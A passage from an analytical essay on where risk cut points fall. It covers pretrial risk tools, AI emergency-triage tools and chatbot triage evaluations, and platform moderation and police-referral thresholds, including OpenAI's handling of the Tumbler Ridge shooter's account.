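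The supervision study is less favorable to the same supporters' case. A matrix that assigns three meetings a month to everyone above a certain score treats people consistently, but the extra meetings have no proven benefit near the cut point. APPR wants judges to use the matrix only after deciding on release, but judges in the two western sites received the score and the recommended conditions before deciding. The drop in release rates suggests that stricter recommendations influenced whether people got out. Leaving the word "detain" out of the matrix won't prevent this if judges see the matrix before they decide.

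The near-identical treatment of Kentucky scores from 6 to 13 supports the case for graded estimates, because it shows that categories hide differences from judges. How much the lost detail matters depends on how well the response to a score works. If supervision or cash bail prevents almost nothing, a finer estimate only describes more precisely a group that shouldn't get either one.

The critics who object to letting a risk category trigger restrictions are most persuasive when they demand that courts test whether a condition works before imposing it. That demand looks reasonable given the results from Dane County and the supervision study. But Kentucky's category triggered a recommendation of leniency, and removing it would probably have led to more money bail. In Dane County, withdrawing the tool would have changed some bail decisions, but the trial results give no indication that it would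 have freed people sooner or put anyone at greater risk. The county would still have had to decide what to do about cash bail.

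## Medical triage: how much of the error comes from the scale?

Courts have little evidence that cash bail or closer supervision works. Emergency departments can be more confident that their response helps, at least for the sickest patients, because someone struggling to breathe plainly benefits from seeing a doctor at once. It is harder to work out who needs a doctor immediately and who can wait. Under-triage means giving a case a less urgent level than it needs, so a sick person waits. Over-triage means giving it a more urgent level than it needs, which can take a bed or a doctor away from someone sicker.

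When testers find that a tool under-triages, the model may have assessed the patient incorrectly. Alternatively, the scale may have no level that fits the right advice, or a cut point may be in the wrong place. The testers may also have misread the tool's answer, or compared it with a standard that other doctors dispute.

### Five levels and three routes

The Emergency Severity Index, the most common triage scale in American emergency departments, assigns its top two levels by danger and its bottom three mostly by how many resources a patient is expected to need. A nurse gives Level 1 to patients who need a life-saving intervention right away, and Level 2 to those who are at high risk, newly confused, or in severe pain or distress. For everyone else, the nurse estimates how many kinds of resources, such as blood tests, scans or intravenous drugs, the visit will take. Patients who need none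 get Level 5, those who need one get Level 4, and those who need two or more get Level 3, unless their vital signs are worrying enough for Level 2.

The triage level shapes what happens to a patient next. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) describes three usual routes. The table shows them beside each level's share of 135,470 US visits from 2007 to 2015, taken from *Emergency department triage prediction of clinical outcomes using machine learning models*.

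| Level | Name | Share of visits | Usual route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Immediate | 1.9% | Immediate care |
| 2 | Emergent | 12.5% | Immediate care |
| 3 | Urgent | 48.7% | Ordinary queue |
| 4 | Semi-urgent | 30.3% | Fast track |
| 5 | Non-urgent | 6.7% | Fast track |

The fast track is a separate stream, often without beds, where staff treat simple problems quickly. Patients at Level 3 can therefore wait longer than patients at Level 4, even though Level 3 is more urgent. Someone with a sprained ankle who gets Level 3 by mistake waits longer, and so does everyone behind them in the ordinary queue. Someone with a serious illness who gets Level 4 may see a clinician sooner, but in an area set up for minor problems.

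Nearly half of all patients share Level 3, which, like the "medium" tier in the earlier example, mixes quite different risks.

### From three probabilities to one level

One AI tool, sold as TriageGO, tries to spread these patients out. It predicts each patient's chances of critical care (intensive care or death in the hospital), emergency surgery within 12 hours of the decision to admit or discharge, and admission to the hospital. It bases these predictions on the patient's age, sex, vital signs, main complaint, medical problems and way of arriving.

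The tool then converts the three probabilities into one recommended level. According to Levin and colleagues, a high enough chance of critical care or emergency surgery leads to Level 1 or 2. For everyone else, the chance of admission determines whether the tool recommends Level 3, 4 or 5. The nurse sees the recommendation and a short written explanation within seconds, and can override it.

Suppose patients with at least a 10% chance of critical care or surgery are assigned Level 2, and for the rest, a 30% chance of admission separates Level 3 from Level 4. These cut points and the patients below are invented.

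| Patient | Critical care | Emergency surgery | Admission | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11% | 1% | 40% | 2 |
| B | 9% | 9% | 45% | 3 |
| C | 1% | 1% | 35% | 3 |
| D | 1% | 1% | 25% | 4 |

If the two urgent outcomes are independent, patient B has about a 17% chance of at least one of them, and patient A has about a 12% chance. But A goes first, because B is just below both cut points. B then joins the same queue as patient C, whose chance is about 2%. Patients C and D are almost alike but take different routes.

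The single level also hides which outcome the tool predicts. A surgeon might want to know about one Level 2 patient and intensive care staff about another. The written explanation may supply some of this information. A department with only three routes can't respond differently to every probability, but it could use the probabilities to decide whom to call first from the Level 3 queue.

AHRQ's *Machine Learning to Improve Patient Triage in the Emergency Department* describes a tool planned for 21 Kaiser Permanente emergency departments in Northern California. The tool is expected to show a separate predicted risk for each outcome, though staff feedback will shape the final display.

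The cut points can also differ between hospitals. ACEP Now (2023) presents the ability to adapt such algorithms to each site's patients, resources and operational goals as an advantage. A patient rated Level 4 at one hospital could therefore be rated Level 3 at another.

### Three emergency departments before and after

Three emergency departments in the Yale New Haven system introduced the tool at different times between May 2021 and April 2023. In a study published in NEJM AI in 2025, researchers compared visits in the 180 days before and after each site began using it, 174,648 in total. Levin and colleagues summarize the main results.

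| Level | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 27.3% | 24.9% |
| 3 | 48.8% | 39.7% |
| 4 and 5 | 23.9% | 35.4% |

(The first row is what remains after subtracting the other two.) The median stay fell by 19 minutes, from 311 to 292, and the researchers attributed 15.6 of those minutes to the tool after adjusting for other changes. The departments also handled 9.6% more visits without adding space or staff.

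Critically ill patients may also have benefited. *AI-enabled triage tool improves ED capacity, equity at Yale New Haven Health*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that time to initial care fell by 33% and time to care for critically ill patients fell by 17.3%. The article is a promotional notice for a webinar about the tool.

The shift toward Levels 4 and 5 doesn't show that the new levels were more accurate, because raising the cutoff between Levels 3 and 4 would have had a similar effect. A better test is how many patients at the lower-acuity levels later needed critical care.

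The study also had no comparison departments that never got the tool, so it can't rule out the effects of other changes at the same time, such as in staffing, the mix of patients or the later stages of the pandemic. The staggered start helps a little, since a single event is less likely to explain the change at all three sites. Levin and colleagues acknowledge that there may be other causes and that the data come from a single health system.

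Several of the researchers have ties to the manufacturer of TriageGO, Beckman Coulter, which belongs to the Danaher group. The 2026 paper lists Danaher Diagnostics and Radiometer, another Danaher company, among its authors' employers. It estimates that the added visits and shorter stays brought the hospitals $12.6 million in extra operating margin under one accounting method and $0.9 million under another. A hospital could therefore have a financial reason to prefer a cut point that sends more people to the fast track, whether or not it makes triage more accurate.

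### Who gets the wrong level

Nurses assigned triage levels unequally before AI tools were introduced. *Race and Ethnicity and Primary Language in Emergency Department Triage* (Joseph, Kennedy and colleagues, 2023) examined 249,829 visits to seven emergency departments. Black and Hispanic patients tended to get less urgent levels than white patients with the same main symptoms, but doctors then evaluated them more intensively. This suggests that nurses had underestimated how much care these patients needed.

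*Enhancing Emergency Department Triage Equity With Artificial Intelligence* (Hinson, Levin and colleagues, 2025) examines whether the tool narrowed such gaps. Hinson, Levin and a third author list Beckman Coulter as an affiliation. According to AI CERTs, a company that sells AI certifications, the share of severe cases that staff recognized rose by 7.7 percentage points for Black patients and 2.4 points for white patients. A secondary account is weak support for such precise numbers. If they are right, they are better evidence for the tool than the shift in levels, because the departments would have caught more severe cases while placing a smaller share of patients at Levels 1 and 2, which a change of cut point alone can't achieve.

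Hinson told ED Management that an algorithm trained on biased past decisions can be expected to repeat them. TriageGO avoids part of this problem because it predicts what happens to patients instead of the triage level a nurse would give them. But one of those outcomes, admission, is also a decision by hospital staff, so it may understate the needs of people who get less care, as costs did in the 2019 health-care algorithm.

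Moving a cut point can't fix every gap. *Overtriage and Undertriage of Children Presenting to the Emergency Department* finds that staff over-triaged more than half of visits for mental or behavioral symptoms and under-triaged about one in 12. Both mistakes were more likely for Black children than for white children. A lower cut point would reduce one mistake and increase the other, so these children need a more accurate assessment.

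Even a patient given the right triage level can wait too long if staff don't act on it. Yale Daily News' *Black, Hispanic and low-income patients deprioritized in YNHH emergency room lines* describes a study at Yale New Haven Hospital in which staff more often passed over Black, Hispanic and Medicaid patients in the queue.

### ChatGPT Health and the four emergencies

People also ask chatbots how urgently they need care, often with no nurse to check the answer. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer health feature of its chatbot, on January 7, 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026, Nature Medicine) reports the best-known test of the feature, run within days of the launch.

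They wrote 30 medical scenarios, each with and without findings such as laboratory results, for a total of 60 vignettes. Each vignette had 16 versions, which varied the patient's race and sex, any obstacle to getting care, and whether the patient passed on a remark such as a friend's reassurance. ChatGPT Health had to answer all 960 prompts with one of four letters:

- A: monitor at home
- B: see a doctor in the next few weeks
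- C: see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours
- D: go to the emergency department now

Three physicians set the correct answers. Half of the vignettes had one correct letter, and the other half had two adjacent letters that were both acceptable. Where only one letter was correct, ChatGPT Health chose it in 35% of A cases, 93% of B cases, 77% of C cases and 48% of D cases. In 33 of its 64 responses to emergencies (52%), it under-triaged the case, always to C.

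Those 64 responses come from only four vignettes, which describe an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous buildup of acid in the blood. In a supplement, Ramaswamy and colleagues break down the errors and add four classic emergencies that they tested separately.

| Emergency | Under-triaged, with findings | Under-triaged, symptoms only |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
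| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection | 0 of 64 | 0 of 64 |

The rate would have been 16% with ketoacidosis alone and 17% with all six emergencies. None of these figures estimates how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in general, because that depends on which emergencies its users have. One of the journal's reviewers also objected that the 16 versions of a vignette barely changed the answers, so the effective sample size was smaller than 960. The exchange is in the peer review file that Ramaswamy and colleagues published with the paper.

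Accepting C as a correct answer for the asthma cases would have removed 28 of the 33 emergency errors. The test already counted C as correct in vignettes where the physicians accepted both C and D, and ChatGPT Health chose it 73% of the time in those. Ramaswamy and colleagues reject C for the asthma cases. The patient had used a rescue inhaler four times, and in the version with findings, rising carbon dioxide pointed to respiratory failure. They write that no experienced clinician would delay such a case.

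ChatGPT Health can show a banner that links to a crisis line, in addition to a triage level. For a patient who had suicidal thoughts and a method in mind, the banner appeared in all 16 versions of the case without laboratory results and in none of the 16 with normal results. The triage level was C in all 32. Normal blood tests don't make such a patient safer, so the banner should have appeared, and neither the scale nor the scoring can explain why it didn't.

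An OpenAI spokesperson told Pulse that the study didn't reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health and that the company continually updates the model. Researchers can test the first claim, at least with similar models.

### The same cases in letters and in prose

The prompt in the Nature Medicine test required ChatGPT Health to rely only on the message and to choose a single letter, even if it would normally ask a question. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, ran two studies to see how much such instructions matter. They tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that have since been superseded, but not ChatGPT Health itself, which was unavailable in their region.

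The first study used 17 new scenarios. In an asthma case that called for emergency care, the researchers changed only the answer format and ran each format 25 times per model. When the models had to choose a letter, GPT-5.2 was right in 16% of runs, Gemini 3 Flash in 24% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none. When they answered in free text, all three recommended emergency care every time. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats. Across all 17 scenarios, accuracy was 64% with exam-style instructions and 70% with ordinary patient messages.

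The second study gave six models the 60 original vignettes, in the version with a white man and no added remarks. The researchers rewrote the vignettes as a patient might put them, without adding or removing facts. A physician checked the rewrites, and the team replaced eight that had changed the content or urgency.

| Message | Answer | Within the accepted range, all 60 vignettes | Emergencies under-triaged, four vignettes |
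|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with explanation and confidence | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient-style | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient-style | One letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |

With patient-style messages, however, the letter format scored almost six points higher than free text overall and cut the under-triage of emergencies by more than half.

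The two results are compatible because a lot of medical advice doesn't match any one letter on the scale. In the symptoms-only ketoacidosis case, the models typically told the patient to check glucose and ketones now, to be seen today, and to go to the emergency department if the readings were high or unavailable. The scale has no letter for being seen today. Two language models acting as judges had to assign each answer a letter based on its main recommendation, ignoring its conditions. One judge marked nine of the 12 answers as C, and the other marked six. When the tested models had to choose the letter themselves, they chose D all 12 times.

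Advice to be seen within hours has to be rounded to C or D. The tested model rounds when it picks a letter, and the judge rounds when the model writes prose. In the first study's asthma case, three models gave advice that was clearly D in their own words but rounded it down when they picked a letter. In the ketoacidosis case, the judges often rounded down. Across 720 pairs of answers to the patient-style messages, one judge marked the letter right and the prose wrong 68 times, and the reverse 22 times. A format can improve accuracy on one case and reduce it on another, so the average depends on which cases are in the test.

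Fraile Navarro and colleagues no longer claim, as they did in an earlier version of their paper, that natural interaction generally restores triage accuracy. They also note that the models produced a new answer for each format. The format may therefore have changed the advice as well as its score, and the experiment can't fully separate these effects.

A physician who reviewed a small, deliberately difficult sample rated 20 of 23 free-text answers as safe and did not think the asthma case had to be D. This is one physician's opinion, but it shows that part of the measured error is disagreement about the standard. The free-text format was also less natural than it sounds. About 60% of the answers gave advice that depended on information the model didn't have, and 37% asked the patient a question that the patient had no chance to answer.

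It is uncertain how much this accounts for ChatGPT Health's errors. ChatGPT Health under-triaged one of the four emergency vignettes in the version that the replication used. Fraile Navarro and colleagues consider this the fair comparison with the six models' 16.7%. But it makes ChatGPT Health look better than it should, because ChatGPT Health answered C in 15 of the 16 versions of the symptoms-only asthma case, and the replication happened to use the one exception.

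### Fifteen chatbots and misplaced cut points

A test of psychiatric cases found nearly the opposite pattern of errors. Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026), in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, gave each chatbot 112 vignettes. Their scale also ran from A to D, with B meaning an assessment within a week and D an immediate one. (Two of the researchers work for Microsoft, which develops a health assistant of its own.)

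The chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%), labeling all 23 as C. They often identified severe deterioration but chose C because there was no current violence or active suicidal intent. Over-triage was far more common, accounting for 763 of the 786 errors. The chatbots were right in only 20% of B cases.

Further analysis suggests that the chatbots differed mainly in where they placed the cut points, and much less in how well they ranked the cases by urgency. Suppose a chatbot internally rates the urgency of four cases at 2, 4, 6 and 8 out of 10, and their correct levels are A, B, C and D. Its ranking is perfect, but if its cut points are at 1, 3 and 5, it labels the cases B, C, D and D, and gets only the last one right. Raising each cut point by two makes all four labels correct without changing the ratings.

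Weilnhammer and colleagues similarly worked out a relabeling rule for each chatbot from one set of messages, then applied it to differently worded messages about the same cases. Relabeling improved accuracy without reducing the number of emergencies identified. The rules still need testing on new cases, since they may have fitted peculiarities of these 112.

All 23 missed emergencies were rated "high" confidence, so a clinic that asked a person to review only the less confident answers would have caught none of them. But the chatbots rated their confidence as high in 95.6% of all answers, so at least 700 of the 786 wrong answers must have had that rating too. ChatGPT Health's confidence percentages were little better at separating correct answers from wrong ones. In their reply to reviewers, Ramaswamy and colleagues report an average confidence of 79% for correct answers and 76% for wrong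 ones, and no significant link between confidence and correctness once they compared answers to the same vignette.

The answer format mattered much less here than in the asthma and ketoacidosis cases. When the researchers removed the four lettered levels from the instructions and asked for one sentence of advice, the chatbots recognized 96% of emergencies, compared with 94% before. They still over-triaged about 40% of all cases, so the lettered levels didn't cause their caution.

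### Model, scale or scoring

The errors most clearly due to the model are those that persist when the scale and scoring stay the same. ChatGPT Health had laboratory results for the patient with ketoacidosis and often named the condition, yet it advised waiting in five of 16 versions. The six models in the replication chose D every time when given the reference version of that prompt. The erratic crisis banner and the sensitivity to reassurance from friends are also problems with the product. In vignettes with two acceptable answers, such reassurance raised the share of shifted recommendations from 3% to 13%.

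The scale causes the error when none of its options matches the right advice. An adult with worsening asthma may need care in a few hours, so a choice between "now" and "within 24 to 48 hours" forces an answer that is either too urgent or not urgent enough. The misplaced cut points in the psychiatric test come partly from the scale and partly from the chatbots. The chatbots ranked the cases fairly well but converted the ranking into levels badly, which a developer might be able to correct without a better model.

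Scoring accounts for the errors that disappear when someone else reads the same answer or applies a different standard. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tests three newer chatbots on questions about breathing problems. Each chatbot's accuracy rose by 11 or 12 points for the same advice when a second, preselected triage level also counted as correct. But in high-risk cases, ChatGPT-5.5 still under-triaged 8% and Grok 4.1 under-triaged 22%. Both were given the same questions and scored the same way, so differences like this probably come from the models.

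Of the errors behind the 52% figure, the five on ketoacidosis look like failures of the model. The 28 on asthma are harder to attribute to a single cause because they combine a cautious standard, a gap in the scale and the chatbot's tendency to choose the less urgent option on either side of that gap. An evaluator could separate these causes better by varying the answer format and having several clinicians judge the advice.

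None of the chatbot tests followed real patients, so they can't show how many people such errors harm. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* found only four eligible real-world studies published from 2015 to November 2025, with under-triage rates from 2% to 17%. All four evaluated tools based on fixed rules or decision trees, and none compared accuracy between social groups.

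## Moderation and threat referral: where should the severe response begin?

Online platforms sort posts and conversations first by the kind of harm, such as terrorism, harassment or child abuse, and then by seriousness, whereas a triage level puts every patient on a single scale of urgency. A classifier, a model that recognizes certain kinds of content, scores each post separately for each policy category. A post might score 0.92 for supporting a terrorist group and 0.10 for hate speech. Each category has its own cut point and its own responses, which may include deleting the post, adding a strike to the user's record, banning the account or reporting the user to the authorities.

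The category can therefore matter more than the score. A platform that is 99% sure a post is spam deletes it, but a platform that is 60% sure a post is a plan to kill someone has a much harder decision.

Some newer classifiers take the written policy as an input, so a developer can move posts from one category to another by rewriting one sentence of the policy, without retraining the model. OpenAI has published teen safety policies that developers can adapt for these classifiers.

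### A newspaper reports on the Taliban

Meta, which owns Facebook, sorts dangerous organizations into tiers and puts the Taliban in Tier 1, the most severe. In January 2022, an Urdu-language newspaper in India posted on Facebook a link to its article about a Taliban announcement that schools and colleges for women and girls would reopen in March. Meta's rules banned praise of a Tier 1 group but allowed news reporting about one.

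The Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation decisions, traced the post's handling in *Mention of the Taliban in News Reporting* (2022). A classifier flagged the post as a possible violation, and a human reviewer decided it broke the rule. Meta removed the post and limited the newspaper's access to features such as live broadcasting. The newspaper appealed, but a second reviewer agreed with the first. The post then joined a queue meant to catch mistaken removals. Meta had fewer than 50 Urdu-speaking reviewers for that queue, and none reviewed the post. Meta admitted the mistake only after the Board chose the case.

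The category fitted badly because it combined the question of whether a post is about the Taliban with the question of whether it praises them. A classifier can easily answer the first, but the second depends on who is speaking and why. A report that a banned group has done something welcome can look like praise.

The category also brought a heavier penalty than most. In February 2023, Meta relaxed its strike system so that most users face a one-day block on posting only at the seventh strike, rising to 30 days at the tenth. But it kept immediate penalties for some categories, including the promotion of dangerous organizations. Meta can therefore penalize a newspaper much more heavily for one post it wrongly labels as promoting the Taliban than for six it wrongly labels as bullying.

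### From a flag to the police

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes a similar sequence for ChatGPT. Automated systems flag a conversation or an account. A trained reviewer reads it in context and can dismiss the flag, ban the user or escalate the case. Staff investigate a small number of escalated cases more deeply, using structured criteria to assess the overall risk. Banned users can appeal.

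OpenAI uses a different test for each response. The table also draws on OpenAI's policy on government data requests (2025) and its child-safety report for the first half of 2025.

| Response | When OpenAI uses it |
|---|---|
| Ban | The user has broken the usage policies |
| Report to police | A conversation indicates an imminent and credible risk of harm to others |
| Release of data to a government without legal process | OpenAI believes in good faith that there is an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury |
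| Message to a linked parent | The system and reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress in a teenager |
| Report to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) | OpenAI identifies child sexual abuse material or child endangerment |

Even when a life is at stake, the response depends on the type of harm. TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’* describes an earlier version of the rules, under which a plan to kill someone else could lead to a police report, while a user who talked about suicide got information about where to find help.

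### Tumbler Ridge

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed eight people and injured 27 others before killing herself. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT in June 2025 without telling the police.

OpenAI's most detailed description of the case is a letter from its vice president of global policy to Canada's minister for AI (O'Leary, 2026). An automated system detected the account, and human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. They banned the account but did not refer it to the police, because they "did not identify credible and imminent planning", which was the company's test for a referral.

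A reviewer can justify a ban by using the conversation to establish that the user broke a rule, but justifying a call to the police requires predicting what the user will do in the physical world. A conversation can clearly break the rules yet provide little evidence about whether an attack is near. When a user meets only the standard for a ban, the company closes the account and doesn't alert anyone outside the company.

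A ban also makes it harder for the company to see what the user does next. OpenAI has a system for detecting banned users who return, but it did not detect the shooter's second account. The company found that account only after her name became public.

OpenAI has since made its referral criteria more flexible, so reviewers can now refer a user who hasn't stated the target, means and timing of an attack. If reviewers needed all three, they would miss most planners who are at all guarded. For example, if each planner had a 50% chance of mentioning each element, independently of the others, only one in eight would mention all three. The drawback is that two reviewers can more easily disagree about the same conversation.

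O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account if the company discovered it today. She also wrote that the company had begun working with experts on the criteria "several months ago", so this work started before the attack. But she did not mention any review of accounts that OpenAI had banned under the older criteria. Without such a review, a lower threshold for referral helps only with new cases.

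### What British Columbia alleges

OpenAI acknowledges that the account was flagged and banned, that the company decided not to refer it to the police, and that there was a second account. In April, its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized to the people of Tumbler Ridge for not alerting the police, according to VOCM, a Canadian radio station. People dispute why the company did not report the account and whether a report would have prevented the attack.

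British Columbia sued OpenAI in federal court in San Francisco on September 21, 2026. The province alleges that reviewers recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) and that the company's leaders refused (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). It relies on reporting by the Wall Street Journal and on whistleblowers (Tech Times UK, 2026, *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*). The province wants damages and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence.

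Victims' families had sued in April. Reuters' *Families of Canadian mass shooting victims sue OpenAI, CEO Altman* (2026) reports their allegation that the company kept quiet because a referral would have exposed how many violent conversations take place on ChatGPT and might have endangered its plans to go public. OpenAI executive Jason Kwon called it "completely untrue" that political or public relations concerns played a part, according to MobileSyrup.

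None of these allegations has been proven in court. OpenAI first argued that the families' cases belong in British Columbia. In November it argued that conversations with AI deserve the same free-speech protection as books and video games (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). It also asked the judge to keep the shooter's ChatGPT conversations sealed, but in early December the judge ordered their release (CP24, 2026, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*).

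The allegation about the reviewers affects the choice of remedy as well as who is to blame. If OpenAI's version is right, the threshold for referral was too high, and more flexible criteria address the problem. If the province is right, the reviewers thought the police should know and their superiors overrode them, and more flexible criteria wouldn't prevent that from happening again.

The province also claims that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy". The chat records can't show whether a call would have prevented it, because that depends on what the police would have done eight months before the attack. In its motions to dismiss, OpenAI argued that the shooting involves local policing, mental-health treatment and firearms regulation. The same services would have had to act on a call.

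### Two hundred referrals

On October 30, OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) points out that the company gave no figure for any earlier quarter and no breakdown by country or type of threat. OpenAI also didn't say how many referrals led to arrests. The figure therefore can't show whether the new criteria work, or even whether they increased the number of referrals.

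OpenAI said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots and linked to two news reports. One concerns a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The farmer spent 54 days in custody and then went home with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies the farmer's guilt and says OpenAI gave investigators only the farmer's side of the conversation. The referral may have saved the child's life, but if the lawyer is right about the transcript, the investigators couldn't see what the farmer was responding to.

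OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but hasn't committed to including outcomes or error rates.

### A father's medical photographs

In August 2022, The New York Times reported the opposite kind of error. A father in San Francisco had photographed his toddler's swollen genitals in February 2021 because a nurse asked for pictures before a video consultation. His phone automatically copied them to Google, whose systems flagged them as child sexual abuse material. Two days after taking the pictures, he lost his account, and with it his email, contacts, years of family photographs and his phone number, because Google was also his mobile carrier.

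Google reported the father to NCMEC, the American clearinghouse for such reports, and the San Francisco police opened an investigation. The investigator concluded that no crime had occurred. He had tried to contact the father, but the phone number and email address no longer worked. Google refused to restore the account even after the father sent it the police report.

Software detects known abuse images by comparing a file's digital fingerprint with a list. These photographs were new, so a model had to classify them by their content, which didn't show that a nurse had requested them. The ban also cut off the channels the police could have used to clear the father sooner, and it stayed in place after they cleared him.

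American law helps explain why companies report suspected child abuse so much more readily than threats of violence. It requires online companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material once they know about it. They risk a fine only for reporting too little, so they have good reason to set a low threshold for reporting. The law allows companies to warn the police of an emergency that threatens someone's life, but doesn't generally require it. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to NCMEC in the first half of 2026, or about 63,000 a quarter. That is roughly 300 times the number of police referrals OpenAI announced for the third quarter. Part of the difference comes from how common each problem is, and OpenAI may file several reports about one user.

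Since the father's case became public, Congress has widened the duty to report. The REPORT Act of 2024 added child sex trafficking and the enticement of children to the offenses companies must report, raised the fines, and required companies to keep reported material for a year instead of 90 days. The act did not give wrongly reported users a new right of appeal.

The European Union's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, addresses both kinds of error. It requires online platforms to explain account suspensions and consider complaints about them. It also requires hosting services to tell the authorities when they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. Suspicion is a much lower threshold than "credible and imminent planning", though it is less clear how the duty applies to private chatbot conversations.

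### Where to put the referral line

In an invented example, a chatbot has 100 million users, 100 of whom are planning a serious attack and discuss it with the bot. An automated system flags 20,000 accounts, including those of 80 planners. It correctly does not flag 99.98% of the other users, but only one in 250 flagged accounts belongs to a planner. Human reviewers then sort the flagged accounts by how complete the plan seems.

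| Accounts that go to the police | Reports | Planners reported | Others reported | Planners missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only complete plans | 100 | 20 | 80 | 80 |
| Also serious but incomplete plans | 1,000 | 50 | 950 | 50 |
| Also violent talk without a plan | 5,000 | 70 | 4,930 | 30 |
| Every flagged account | 20,000 | 80 | 19,920 | 20 |

OpenAI's change of criteria resembles a move from the first row to the second. That move finds 30 more planners, but the police also receive referrals for 870 more people who aren't planning anything, or 29 for each extra planner. The next lower threshold adds 199 such people for each extra planner. The lowest adds about 1,500 and still misses the 20 planners whom the automated system never flagged.

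Suppose the police stop half of the attacks they hear about. Moving to the second row then prevents 15 attacks and causes 58 needless inquiries for each one prevented. Many people would accept that to prevent a school shooting. Moving from the second row to the third causes almost 400 needless inquiries for each attack prevented, and it is harder to judge whether that is acceptable.

The calculation changes if the police run out of time. Say they can investigate 1,000 reports properly, but with 5,000 they can only skim each one and so stop a tenth of the attacks. They would prevent 25 attacks in the second row and only 7 in the third, although the third contains more of the planners.

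### Arguments for a low line and a high one

People who favor a low threshold for referring threats to the police can argue that a needless inquiry may frighten and humiliate someone, but a missed attack can kill a classroom of children. The police may also know things that a chatbot company doesn't, such as whether the person owns a gun or whether relatives have already called for help. A company that waits for a complete plan is judging the threat alone when it could judge it better with the police.

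The company also has its own interests. Even if the allegations about OpenAI's motives are false, the public has little reason to let a business decide privately how much danger justifies a warning. In an earlier statement, the B.C. government (2026) called for Canada-wide standards with clear reporting thresholds for all AI companies. Shared thresholds would also let outsiders compare companies' referrals.

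Supporters of a high threshold for referral can point out that "a police inquiry" may mean armed officers at the door of someone in a mental health crisis. A referral names a specific person, whereas a police or military threat level is used to prepare a whole force or region. In all four rows of the example, most of the people named planned nothing. Some were writing fiction, and others were describing angry thoughts they would never act on. If users learn that such conversations reach the police, they may stop having them. A chatbot would then lose its chance to calm someone down or point them to help, and people who are planning violence would also learn to keep quiet.

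Using the same referral threshold worldwide is also dangerous, because a referral that leads to a careful visit in one country may lead to torture in another. And a company that reads private conversations and passes them to the police can give officers material they would otherwise need a warrant to see.

The case for setting the line below "complete plans" seems strong. Planners have obvious reasons to leave out details, and OpenAI now says it would refer the Tumbler Ridge account. How far below is much less certain, because no company has published the numbers needed to fill in a table like this one for its own users. The answer also depends on what happens after a referral. A call from a trained crisis worker harms an innocent person less than a raid does, so if it works as well, it can be used at a lower level of risk.

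### Predicted age

Some categories change what a person may do even when nothing suggests the person is dangerous. OpenAI estimates users' ages from signals such as their behavior. According to its *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, OpenAI automatically places users in a separate version of the product if the system estimates they are under 18 or if they give an age from 13 to 17.

The estimate then determines whether a user gets the teen version. That version hides explicit links in search results by default, according to OpenAI's *Strong Teen Safety Protections*. In October, OpenAI said it would also stop giving teenagers practical information about weapons and security systems, even if nothing in their chats suggests violent intent. A 30-year-old locksmith whom the system misclassifies as a teenager could therefore lose answers that help with work.

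Adults in this position can confirm their age through an outside company called Persona (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*). Some will dislike having to prove their age to a third party to ask about locks. Where the law on automated decisions applies, these adults may also have a right to ask for human review.

OpenAI hasn't said how many users it puts in the wrong version, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). Counting successful appeals would give a misleading estimate. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 users are teenagers, and that the system recognizes 90 of them but also misplaces 45 of the 900 adults. A third of the people in the teen version are then adults, and most of them will probably notice and complain, but the ten teenagers with adult permissions have no reason to. If OpenAI judged the system by its appeals, it would see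 only the misplaced adults, and might raise the cut point when it should lower it.

A low threshold is easier to defend here than for police referrals. An adult wrongly classified as a minor loses a few features and can get them back, but a false police report is much harder to undo.

Predicted age also affects whom OpenAI alerts about violence. Since July 2026, OpenAI has alerted parents when it deactivates their teenager's account over violence, provided they have linked their own account to it. For those families, the alert adds a response between a silent ban and a call to the police. It isn't available when the user is an adult or the parents haven't linked an account.

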